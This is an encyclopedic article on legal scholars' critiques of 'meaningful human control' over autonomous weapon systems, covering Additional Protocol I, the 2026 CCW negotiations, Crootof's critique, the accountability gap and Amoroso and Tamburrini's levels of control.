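# Scholarly critiques of meaningful human control in international humanitarian law

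## The concept, the law behind it and the weapons it covers

Meaningful human control is a proposed requirement that people keep real, not merely formal, control over weapons and attacks. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A British campaign group brought it into use in 2013. No treaty in force contains the phrase, but diplomats, military officers, engineers and the Red Cross have used it since then, mostly as a name for whatever people must not give up when weapons find their own targets.

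Many scholars of international humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought, object to the phrase "meaningful human control". Some find it too unclear to work as a legal rule. Others think it assumes a single person deciding on a single attack, which is seldom how modern militaries operate, and a few doubt that the law requires a human to make that decision. Their objections depend on details of the weapons and the legal duties that the popular label "killer robots" tends to leave out.

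### Weapons that select their own targets

Most writers start from the definition in United States policy, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law at Newcastle University, quotes it in Jurist's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* and adds that the category now includes weapons in service. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, and weapons in service have met it for a long time, with two of the standard examples dating from the 1980s.

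Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy puts on its ships as a last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it searches the sky with its own radar, identifies threats by their speed and course, tracks them and fires. It fires again if the target is still coming. A sailor switches this mode on and can switch it off, but nobody approves each burst, and a missile flying just above the waves may hit only seconds after it is detected.

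Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, operates for much longer. It is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars, and it circles there for hours while its receiver scans for radar signals. When the receiver picks up a signal that matches one stored in its memory, the aircraft dives on the source and explodes. The crew chose the area and the kind of target but not the specific radar, which they may not have known existed.

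That last point separates Harpy from an ordinary guided missile. A pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile at an enemy aircraft also cannot steer it afterwards, but the pilot has chosen the aircraft. Harpy's crew chooses a description, which specialists call a target profile, and the weapon compares what its sensors detect with that profile. A profile might be a radar's signal or the heat and shape of a tank. Whether the weapon attacks only what it lawfully may depends on how well the profile fits those targets. A radar signal fits fairly well, but profiles of people fit less well. An article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), gives the example of software trained on pictures of riflemen that learns to look for a person holding something long and thin. A weapon using it might attack a civilian with an umbrella or on crutches.

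Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* sorted weapons by the role they leave for a person. A weapon with a person in the loop attacks only when someone approves that attack. A weapon with a person on the loop attacks by itself while someone supervises and can veto. A weapon with people out of the loop attacks without anyone's approval or supervision. Phalanx in automatic mode has a sailor on the loop, and Harpy, once launched, has people out of the loop. The same manufacturer's later Harop puts a person back in the loop by sending video to an operator who can approve the dive or break it off.

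These labels are useful, but they record only what a person may do in the last moments before an attack, not what the person knows. A sailor with three seconds to react has little real chance to use a veto. A crew that sends a Harpy over open sea may have a firm idea of what the weapon will hit, if the crew has good reason to think that only enemy warships there carry the radar it targets. Public descriptions of new weapons often do not make clear which label applies. Winter's example of recent hardware is Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. It detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, but whether it meets the American definition depends on who or what fires them.

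States had no common definition of autonomous weapons until 4 September 2026, when the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses them under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed on one by consensus. The legal scholar Aurel Sari examined it the following month in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The definition covers a set of weapons and other technology, "operating together", that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", resulting in loss of life. A gun that could only shoot down missiles would seem not to meet the condition about loss of life, but Phalanx probably does, since it can also hit a crewed aircraft.

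Sari's main worry is about the boundaries of a weapon system. Earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, so a part counted only if the weapon needed it to work. He gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Because the battery can fire without the data, the station was not part of the weapon under the older wording. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a network, one sensor may find a candidate target, another node may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change from hour to hour. The group's chair maintained that the new words mean the same as the old ones. Sari doubts it, and he points out that equipment that is not a weapon might count as part of one merely because it *could* feed into an attack. If he is right, anyone who demands human control over "the weapon" will first have to determine what the weapon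 includes.

### The rules that govern an attack

The most relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object's status can therefore change. A bridge may be a military objective while a tank column needs it and a civilian object a few days later. An air-defence radar is a simpler case, because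 it is military equipment by nature.

Proportionality concerns civilians near a lawful target. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a commander who launches an attack expecting to kill forty civilians for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if the bomb turns out to be a dud. Killing forty civilians through an accident that no reasonable person could have foreseen does not break it. The Protocol gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, so people have to make the comparison case by case, and reasonable commanders can disagree about the result.

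Article 57 sets out precautions in attack, the practical steps that put the other two rules into effect. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. Someone must cancel or suspend the attack if new information shows that the target is unlawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Where circumstances permit, the attacker must also warn civilians who may be affected. States largely agree that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, given everything known at the time, including military considerations. Sari's critique of human control concerns what verification involves in detail and who in a military does which part of it.

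All these duties fall on people, and on the states and armed groups for which they act. Article 57 refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the drafters in the 1970s had only human beings in mind. A munition cannot breach the Protocol, and almost nobody in the diplomatic talks disputes this. *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed a passage in the March 2026 negotiating text which recognised "that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The disagreement is over whether people can discharge their duties before launch, by choosing the right weapon for the right place, or whether some of the duties require a person to be judging the situation when the weapon strikes.

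Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to conduct a weapons review, which determines whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can reject a weapon that nobody could aim at a specific military target, or attach conditions, such as a ban on use in towns. They cannot decide in advance whether a particular launch will be lawful, because that depends on who is nearby at the time.

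### How the phrase arose

The campaign group Article 36, which introduced the phrase, took its name from this provision. In March 2013 a British defence minister assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. The group replied in April 2013 with a short paper, *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, pressing the government to explain what this assurance meant. A person who switches a machine on in the morning controls it in some sense, but the group wanted a commitment to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

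In "meaningful human control over individual attacks", the word "meaningful" excludes control that is only nominal. Richard Moyes of Article 36 later explained the reasoning in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016). He argued that almost everyone rejects a machine that applies force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer lights up, without understanding what is going on, does not really provide any. "Over individual attacks" excludes control exercised only at the factory or once at the start of a campaign. Later uses often omit this phrase, unfortunately, since it is the more precise part. It also raises the difficult question of where one attack stops and the next begins.

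States quickly took up the new phrase, and delegations used it throughout the first meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in May 2014. By then only five states had called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. The phrase was easier to support than a ban. A ban would require governments to give something up, and in 2014 nobody could say exactly what, because there was no agreed definition. A broad one might have covered Phalanx and similar defences that many navies rely on. A government could endorse meaningful human control and keep every weapon it owned, on the view that its own forces already exercised it. The phrase was also hard to oppose, and it shifted the talks from machines that did not yet exist to the role people should play, a subject to which diplomats and generals could contribute.

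None of this required agreement on what the phrase meant, and several organisations and scholars soon drew up differing lists of criteria. The United States never adopted the phrase, preferring its own standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Campaigners could reasonably accept vagueness at that stage because it got many governments to talk about the same thing, but to a lawyer who has to tell a commander what the rule forbids, it looks more like a problem that someone will have to resolve later.

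### The negotiations in 2026

Progress has been slow. In 2023 the parties to the Convention instructed the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and from 2024 the Dutch chair did so through successive drafts known as the rolling text, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. The chair's phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the April 2026 version, which Winter quotes, such judgement and control "is needed to ensure the use and effects" of these weapons comply with international law. Some delegates treat this phrase and "meaningful human control" as interchangeable. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, noted that one delegation in the January 2026 consultations wanted to prohibit systems that do not allow for "meaningful human control or"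 the chair's version. According to Hankyoreh 21, Pakistan's delegation explained in September 2025 that judgement means answering the legal questions of whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm is excessive and whether everything feasible has been done to reduce it, while control means the ability to act on the answers by starting, stopping or redirecting an attack.

The April draft also spelled out some of what the formula meant in practice. States were to operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, ensure that people could anticipate and control the effects, prevent the system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters, keep the ability to deactivate it in time and confine it to a defined perimeter. Much of this detail was later removed. Hankyoreh 21 compared the draft of 5 June with the report that the experts adopted in September and found that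 the report omitted the provisions on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, a limit on the number of engagements and the rule against changing targets or mission parameters without human approval. Portugal and Pakistan defended the wording "human judgement and control" against "control and human judgement", in which "human" no longer modifies "control", so a machine might do the controlling. The magazine reports that the United States and others removed "human control" from the text.

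The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention, in Geneva in November 2026, then had to decide what to do with the experts' work. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging negotiations, with five against (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea) and nine abstaining (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). But the Convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of 128 states can block a text. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft at about two in the morning on the last night still included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions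 was gone.

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, Jurist reported on 22 November. In Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), the Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wants new law said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". In a 2026 statement, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Earlier that week, it had urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve "meaningful human control over use of force". The 2013 phrase is still in use, but states have not agreed on its wording or on whether the eventual text will be binding.

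### A munition that hunts radars

Suppose an armed force launches a single Harpy-type munition. It searches an area of 10 by 10 kilometres for two hours and attacks any emitter whose signal matches that of a given air-defence radar. One such radar stands beside an inhabited apartment block. The case is invented, but armies already have the technology it requires.

The rule of distinction raises the fewest problems. The radar is a military objective, and its signal is good evidence of what it is. A decoy transmitter could fool the munition, but the people who launched it would still have directed it only at a class of military objects.

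Proportionality is harder because the munition's receiver detects radio signals and cannot detect apartments or the people in them. A person therefore has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and has to do so before launch unless an operator can watch and intervene. Destroying an air-defence radar may open airspace to friendly aircraft, which is a large advantage. The expected civilian harm might be close to nil if the radar is in an empty field, but an attack on this radar might harm a dozen families. The people at the launcher have approved both possibilities, because they approved a target profile and a search area of 100 square kilometres. If they know about the apartment block, they can shrink the search area, shorten the time or use a different weapon. If they do not know, the question under Article 57 is whether they could feasibly have found out. The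 duty to cancel an attack does little good if the excessive harm becomes apparent after launch and the munition has no data link for calling it off.

A weapons review would probably not prevent this launch. Reviewers could cite plenty of lawful uses, over the sea or a desert front, and approve the munition with a warning about towns. The list in the April 2026 draft would not clearly rule it out either. The munition stays within a defined perimeter and cannot rewrite its own target profile, and officers launch it under an ordinary chain of command. Timely deactivation depends on the data link. The remaining requirement is to anticipate and control the effects. A closely related clause in the June draft, which divided the delegations in September, would have prohibited use where people cannot foresee and limit the effects of an attack as humanitarian law requires. According to Hankyoreh 21,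 Israel's delegation replied that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available beforehand, and does not make foresight of the weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States thought the clause redundant. Austria answered that the clause fully reflected existing obligations and that nobody had objected to it for years. Launchers who had studied the area carefully but missed the apartment block might well have acted lawfully on Israel's reading. It would matter a good deal on Austria's that nobody could tell where in those 100 square kilometres the warhead would explode.

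It is hard to say whether anyone exercised meaningful human control over this attack, partly because the meaning of the term is uncertain. Setting the area, duration and target profile may give a person enough control, or control may require knowledge of the particular radar and what is near it. Similarly, a human decided on the "individual attack" if that phrase refers to the launch, but not if it refers to the dive. A sharper definition could in principle settle these uncertainties.

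An agreed definition of "meaningful human control" would not settle whether the requirement can be applied. Intelligence officers may have supplied the radar's signal, planners the search area and a commander the order, while engineers fixed years earlier how close a match the receiver needs. The operator at the launcher may have known less than any of them. A military would still have to work out which of these people must have control, when, and whether they could exercise it as fast as the weapon works. Critics of the phrase's meaning and critics of its application often sound alike, but a better definition would answer only those who object to its meaning.

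## Rebecca Crootof: the concept is vague and can conflict with targeting law

Rebecca Crootof, then a research scholar at Yale Law School, set out her critique in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). She thinks a vague standard can be useful in international law, as long as nobody reads it in a way that weakens distinction, proportionality or precautions in attack. When she wrote, hardly any state openly opposed meaningful human control, and some writers had concluded that it was already binding customary law. Crootof replied that states had accepted the phrase without agreeing on what it required.

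### Three states and one phrase

Crootof imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control. State X takes it to mean that a person gives informed approval to each of the weapon's actions. State Y thinks it is enough that an operator can watch the weapon and veto its actions. State Z thinks the original programming already provides the necessary control. All three could sign the same treaty and then field different weapons. State X would have to stop using Phalanx in automatic mode. State Y could keep Phalanx but would have to give up Harpy, which nobody supervises after launch. State Z could keep both.

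Real governments and campaigners have held views close to these. Crootof notes that supporters of a ban favour State X's reading because it permits only weapons that wait for a person. For State Z, she cites a report from the 2014 talks in Geneva, where an American delegate implied that humans would of course control autonomous weapons, since humans program them. She also quotes Mark Gubrud, a physicist who opposes such weapons and rejected that idea, saying that the programmer may be satisfied with the machine's decisions but is "not controlling it when it makes those decisions". The dictionary meaning of "control" does not settle the disagreement, because someone who sets a boiler's timer controls the heating in one sense, while in another sense nobody is controlling it when it runs overnight.

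Crootof accepts that some cases are easy. A well-trained, well-informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does is clearly in control. Someone who only presses a button when a computer prompts them, as in Moyes's example, is a "human rubber stamp", and probably a scapegoat if something goes wrong. Many cases fall between these two and are harder to judge. Her example is cyber defence, where software may have to respond to an intrusion faster than any person could approve the response, and where attacking software faces defences that are just as fast. She thinks it would be dangerous to require timely approval of every action there. She asks whether cyberspace needs its own standard and leaves the question open.

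### Four lists of criteria

By 2016 several groups had proposed criteria for "meaningful" control, and Crootof compares four of their lists. The strictest came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of researchers who favour limits on military robots. In a statement to the Geneva meeting of May 2014, ICRAC (2014) named three "minimum necessary conditions". The weapon's commander or operator must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack and be able to respond if anything has changed since the planning stage. Someone must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack might hit. There must also be a means of stopping the attack quickly.

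Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, instead begins with weapons that armed forces already use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows of it only through sensors and computers, and another computer steers the missile. A soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that fire without approval for each shot. Horowitz and Scharre considered people to be in control in all these cases and looked for what the cases have in common. They found that people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon and have enough information to ensure that they act lawfully. They also included good design, testing and training, so that operators can control the weapon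 effectively.

In a 2016 paper for the campaign group Article 36, Moyes writes that the machine should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. The users need accurate information about the outcome they seek, the technology and where they will use it. They must be able to judge and act in good time, with some potential to intervene later, and there must be accountability "to a certain standard".

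Crootof's fourth list comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). She overstates the ICRC's position by presenting the list as what meaningful human control "entails". In April 2016 the ICRC said only that the ability to control existing weapons "seems to be closely linked to" their predictability and reliability, and to strict limits on such things as the task, targets, area and time of operation. It also listed scope for human oversight and the ability to deactivate the weapon "if need be". It said it was still unclear whether control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control while the weapon selects and attacks targets. State Z differs from the other two on a similar point.

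These lists overlap less than they seem to. ICRAC requires a way to stop every attack. Horowitz and Scharre reject this requirement because it has no precedent in war, while Article 36 thinks such a capacity may be necessary when a weapon operates for a long time. Only Article 36 lists accountability as an element. Horowitz and Scharre expect it to follow when someone decides with enough information. ICRAC focuses mainly on what a person is thinking around the time of the attack, whereas the Red Cross focuses mainly on limits that people set in advance. A crew that confined a Harpy to a small patch of sea for ten minutes would satisfy much of the Red Cross's list and very little of ICRAC's.

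Crootof thinks this kind of detail moves the debate forward "in a productive way", but she expects the disagreement to continue over new terms, such as "informed decisions", "sufficient information" or "proper training". More lists have appeared since, including one from the UN Secretary-General in 2024.

Horowitz and Scharre, for example, explain that "sufficient information" means enough to make an informed decision about whether the attack is lawful. To know how much that is, a commander has to go back to the duty to verify targets under Article 57. If that is the whole standard, meaningful human control adds nothing to existing rules, and if it requires more, somebody has to say how much more. Horowitz and Scharre are aware of the problem. They describe one school of thought that treats meaningful human control as a means of ensuring compliance with existing law, and a "more maximalist"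 one that treats it as a new principle on a par with distinction and proportionality, but they do not choose between them.

Article 36 acknowledges the same difficulty. It says that using a weapon to attack each vehicle in a group of fighting vehicles might be reasonable if they are in a bounded area that the commander knows about. As the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about what is around them, and at some point knows too little to make a real legal judgement. Neither the existing law nor the four elements identify that point. Moyes argues that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would be just as vague until states work out the detail, and that critics who focus on the word "meaningful" miss its purpose, which is to mark where that detail is needed. This defence of the adjective seems right, but it does not tell the commander what to do before states have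 worked out the detail.

Crootof also finds no agreement on what people must control. It might be the whole weapon system, only its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, or each individual attack. An attack has several aspects: why someone is a target, how much and what kind of force is used, whom it harms, and when and where it happens. A person can control some of these and not others, as when Harpy's crew chooses the type of target but not the exact place or moment of the attack.

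The relevant level of command is just as uncertain. One commander sets the rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force, another orders a particular attack, and a soldier carries it out. Horowitz and Scharre call the decision at each of these levels "significant and meaningful", and Merel Ekelhof later built a separate critique on how control is distributed along the chain of command. The official report of the 2015 Geneva meeting, which Crootof quotes, records several states' view that the concept was "too vague, subjective and unclear".

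### Why a vague rule might still be useful

Crootof does not conclude that states should drop the phrase. International law depends on states' consent, and states often find it easier to accept a general principle first and work out its content later. For example, they endorsed a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. Flexible wording can also rule out extreme technological developments without anyone having to foresee every new weapon. A complete ban would be clearer, but Crootof had argued in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) that it would probably fail because states will not give up "otherwise lawful and uniquely effective weaponry".

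Crootof mainly compares meaningful human control with two restrictions that already apply to all weapons. A weapon must not be indiscriminate by nature, which means that its users must be able to direct it at lawful targets. It also must not cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Neither rule sets a measurable threshold. Both clearly prohibit some weapons and clearly allow others, but people can disagree in good faith about the weapons in between. In her example, campaigners said that anti-personnel landmines were inherently indiscriminate and therefore already unlawful, and the United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time, were not. She suggests that a prohibition on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control could join these two rules, and that states would gradually work out what it means by applying it in their weapons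 reviews.

The landmine example slightly weakens Crootof's argument. The general rule did not settle the dispute, and campaigners got their prohibition only through a separate 1997 treaty that names the weapon and that the United States has not joined. Weapons reviews may not help much more, because states seldom publish them and so can learn little from each other's practice. Courts and expert committees interpreted the right to life over several decades, but the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no such body.

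Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, are more pessimistic about ambiguity. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), they concede that it sometimes defuses tension between states but argue that much of the time it "ends in disappointment". They predicted that the United States would accept the phrase "meaningful human control" and declare that its own weapons complied, while campaigners would read it as excluding every truly autonomous weapon. They also expected some other advanced militaries to urge the standard on their rivals while secretly developing weapons that ignored it. The United States instead resisted the wording. But the dispute in September 2026 over whether "human" modified "control" as well as "judgement" suggests that states had not resolved the underlying disagreement.

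### No reading may weaken the existing rules

Crootof would tolerate vagueness about meaningful human control only above what she calls an interpretive floor. However the concept is defined, it may add to the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions but must not weaken them. Greater control usually supports these rules, because it lets an operator take more precautions in an attack. But a definition of control conflicts with them if it is so strict that a commander has to give up a weapon that would have caused less harm.

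Crootof tests this on ICRAC's three conditions, drawing on Horowitz and Scharre. Soldiers have lacked perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and they have never been able to recall a thrown rock. If every attack required full awareness and a means of stopping it, many ordinary weapons would be unlawful. Horowitz and Scharre add that a definition under which control has almost never existed in war does little to identify what is new about autonomy. Crootof is also concerned that troops who rely on fast defensive systems might have to wait for someone's "active cognitive participation" while a missile approaches.

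ICRAC did not intend this last result. It said in the same statement that weapons such as Phalanx and Mantis, a German system that shoots down rockets and shells, "may be acceptable when used defensively against military objects". It did not regard them as fully autonomous, because they perform a small set of fixed actions in predictable surroundings under constant human monitoring. But its three conditions make no exception for such weapons, and a sailor with three seconds to react cannot deliberate about the nature of a target. Crootof's criticism therefore applies to the wording of ICRAC's conditions, but not to the weapons ICRAC was worried about.

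Crootof gives the example of a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The munition keeps the aircrew out of danger. Because it is accurate, it also needs less explosive force, so it is less likely to harm nearby civilians. If a strict rule on human control required the commander to send the bomber because a pilot can look at the target and turn back, the rule would conflict with the duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm.

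It is less clear how often this would happen. A person chooses the target of most guided munitions, so a strict rule would prohibit them mainly if it required that they be recallable in flight. Such a rule would also prohibit the pilot's bomb. The example is more persuasive for autonomous weapons, but there it depends on Crootof's forecast that they will combine distance, accuracy and lethality better than today's munitions do.

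Her conclusion also goes further than her argument. She would reject any definition that puts human control ahead of safety "at the cost of increased risk to soldiers and civilians". The three rules that make up her floor protect civilians. Danger to the attacker's own troops counts to some extent in judging what is feasible, but the rules do not give it equal weight. A definition that made attacks riskier for pilots but left civilians as safe as before would breach none of the three.

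Anderson and Waxman have a related objection that applies however strictly "meaningful human control" is defined. They say that the core principles of the law of armed conflict, including necessity and humanity, all regulate the effects of fighting. Meaningful human control, if it adds anything, requires a certain *way* of fighting regardless of the effects. If an autonomous machine someday causes less harm than one under human control, they want the law to leave room for preferring it. They therefore propose rules that are neutral between humans and machines and depend only on which performs better.

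The law is less uniform than this suggests. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare, even where it might spare people whom bullets would kill. States can prohibit a way of fighting if they think they have good reason to. Anderson and Waxman can fairly ask the advocates of human control for a reason other than the number of casualties.

Humans have to make legal judgements about each attack, and the group Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will stretch the idea of "an attack" until one judgement covers a wide area and a long time. People might then weigh expected harm against military advantage once for a whole operation, which could look proportionate in total even if it included strikes that would have been unlawful if assessed separately. If this is right, requiring human control over individual attacks helps preserve the existing rules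 that Crootof treats as a floor. Crootof treats such a requirement as an addition that might damage those rules, and she does not consider that they might erode without it.

### The accountability gap

Many people support meaningful human control because they fear that nobody would answer for unlawful killings by an autonomous weapon. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), lists accountability for unlawful acts among the benefits of requiring such control. In a passage Crootof quotes, the two organizations say the requirement would "avoid the accountability gap". The term refers to serious violations of international humanitarian law for which nobody is criminally liable.

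Crootof says the requirement will not close the gap unless international criminal law also changes. War crimes require wilful action, so a prosecutor must prove intent or recklessness, as she explains in *War Torts* (2016). A properly trained operator with good information might launch a well-tested, largely predictable weapon that then does something nobody expected. Her examples in the same article are sinking a cruise ship, destroying a village and downing a passenger jet. The operator did not intend the deaths or recklessly disregard the risk of them, and neither did the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer. No one would have committed a crime, even if investigators could establish exactly who was in control. Crootof adds that no one *should* be criminally liable in such a case.

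Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) draws on Crootof's account and distinguishes causing an attack from being legally responsible for it. A commander's order may be among the causes of an attack, but the commander's legal responsibility depends on intent, knowledge or recklessness, which unpredictable machine behaviour makes harder to prove. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq and killed the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre use this case to show how a machine can pick the wrong target without any person having chosen it.

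Crootof is right that control does not guarantee that someone will be guilty. However, her example involves a fairly undemanding form of control, close to what Horowitz and Scharre propose, in which the operator deploys the weapon and the weapon picks the targets. If a person had to approve every target, as State X requires, fewer such surprises would be possible. An operator who has also seen that a building is full of people and attacks it anyway will find it hard to deny recklessness. Stricter control could therefore narrow the gap, though not close it.

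What remained would look much like ordinary war, where soldiers make honest mistakes that no court can punish. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, concedes that human warfare already has an accountability gap but argues that nobody should accept it as inevitable.

In *War Torts*, Crootof proposes an international regime of "war torts", modelled on the civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause. States would be responsible for the wrongs that follow from using effective but inherently unpredictable weapons, whether or not a guilty person could be found. Victims would receive compensation, and states would have a reason to be careful. Anderson and Waxman also focus on states rather than individuals. They think the law of war protects people best when it puts pressure on a whole side,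 and they would not give up a weapon that reduces harm merely to ensure there is always someone to prosecute. Unlike a trial, though, compensation does not establish that a particular person did wrong.

### Amoroso and Tamburrini's reply

Daniele Amoroso of the University of Cagliari and Guglielmo Tamburrini of the University of Naples Federico II agree with much of the complaint about vagueness. In 2019 they called the requirement "little more than an empty box". In *Filling the Empty Box*, they propose asking why people want human control and deriving its content from the answers.

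They find three reasons. First, autonomous weapons may break the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, partly because machine-learning systems make bizarre mistakes that a person would easily notice. A person therefore has to act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm. Second, the weapons may leave nobody criminally responsible, so a person has to be in a position to bear legal responsibility. Third, the weapons may offend human dignity, because people whose lives are at stake could not appeal to their attacker's humanity. A person, as a moral agent, therefore has to make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy combatants.

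A person can do these jobs only with suitable training and equipment. Operators must know the weapon's likely limits and be able to understand both the data it is processing and its reasons for proposing a target. In the longer version of their argument, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, admit that many learning systems could not meet this condition, and they conclude that weapons which fail it are incompatible with meaningful human control. They then adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

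1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets on the basis of a mission that people defined beforehand.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon. Any lower level of human control requires an exception that states have agreed on internationally, setting out what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. Level 3 may be enough for targets that planners already know about and have mapped, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. In simple surroundings without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, level 3 is also the minimum for attacks on people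 or on occupied vehicles and buildings, so that somebody can check whether the people there have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Level 4 is acceptable only for purely defensive systems such as Phalanx.

Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming make a weapon less predictable, which counts in favour of levels 1 and 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the choice of target can be traced "entirely and reliably" to a human.

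This answers much of Crootof's complaint. It almost completely rejects State Z's position, confines State Y's to defensive weapons, and gives State X roughly what it wants everywhere else. It also deals with the catapult, because the thrower chooses the target and starts the attack, which is level 1, and nobody needs to be able to call the stone back. The longer paper was a report for ICRAC, so the organisation whose 2014 conditions Crootof had criticised was now publishing a proposal with an explicit exception for Phalanx.

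Some vagueness remains in borderline cases, however. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a salvo of missiles that divide a line of enemy tanks among themselves. They class the attack as level 1 because a person had identified that specific line, even though each missile picks its own tank. They also discuss Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets within a "kill box" marked out by the operator. They call this a borderline case, but say that the missile seems to choose the targets and that they would not make an exception for it. They point out that Britain's rules of engagement in Afghanistan ruled out an early version that worked only in this way, and that the Royal Air Force asked in 2007 for a modification that would let a person select the target by laser. The distinction between the tanks and the kill box depends on how specific a person's description must be to count as choosing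 the targets. Article 36 faced the same uncertainty with its dispersing vehicles.

The default is still useful because it settles doubtful cases. Until states agree on an exception, a person must choose the target, and a commander can follow that instruction without first working out what "meaningful" means. But in any forum that works by consensus, one objecting state could keep a harmless weapon off the list of exceptions.

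It is harder to judge whether the model stays above Crootof's floor. The fail-safe role exists to protect civilians, so it should not conflict with distinction or proportionality as long as people catch the machine's errors. If a machine proved more reliable without a person, this role would give no reason to keep one. The role of moral agent still would, because its purpose is not to reduce harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore supply the kind of reason that Anderson and Waxman ask for in their objection, but Anderson and Waxman would give it no weight because they would judge a weapon only by its effects. The model also does not guarantee a conviction after every unlawful attack. It ensures that a particular person approved or could have stopped most attacks, but that person may have made an honest mistake.

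### The radar-hunting munition

Crootof's three states would disagree about the first section's munition, which searches 100 square kilometres for two hours. State X would forbid the launch because nobody approves the attack on the particular radar beside the apartment block. State Y would forbid it unless an operator could watch and intervene, and State Z would have no objection.

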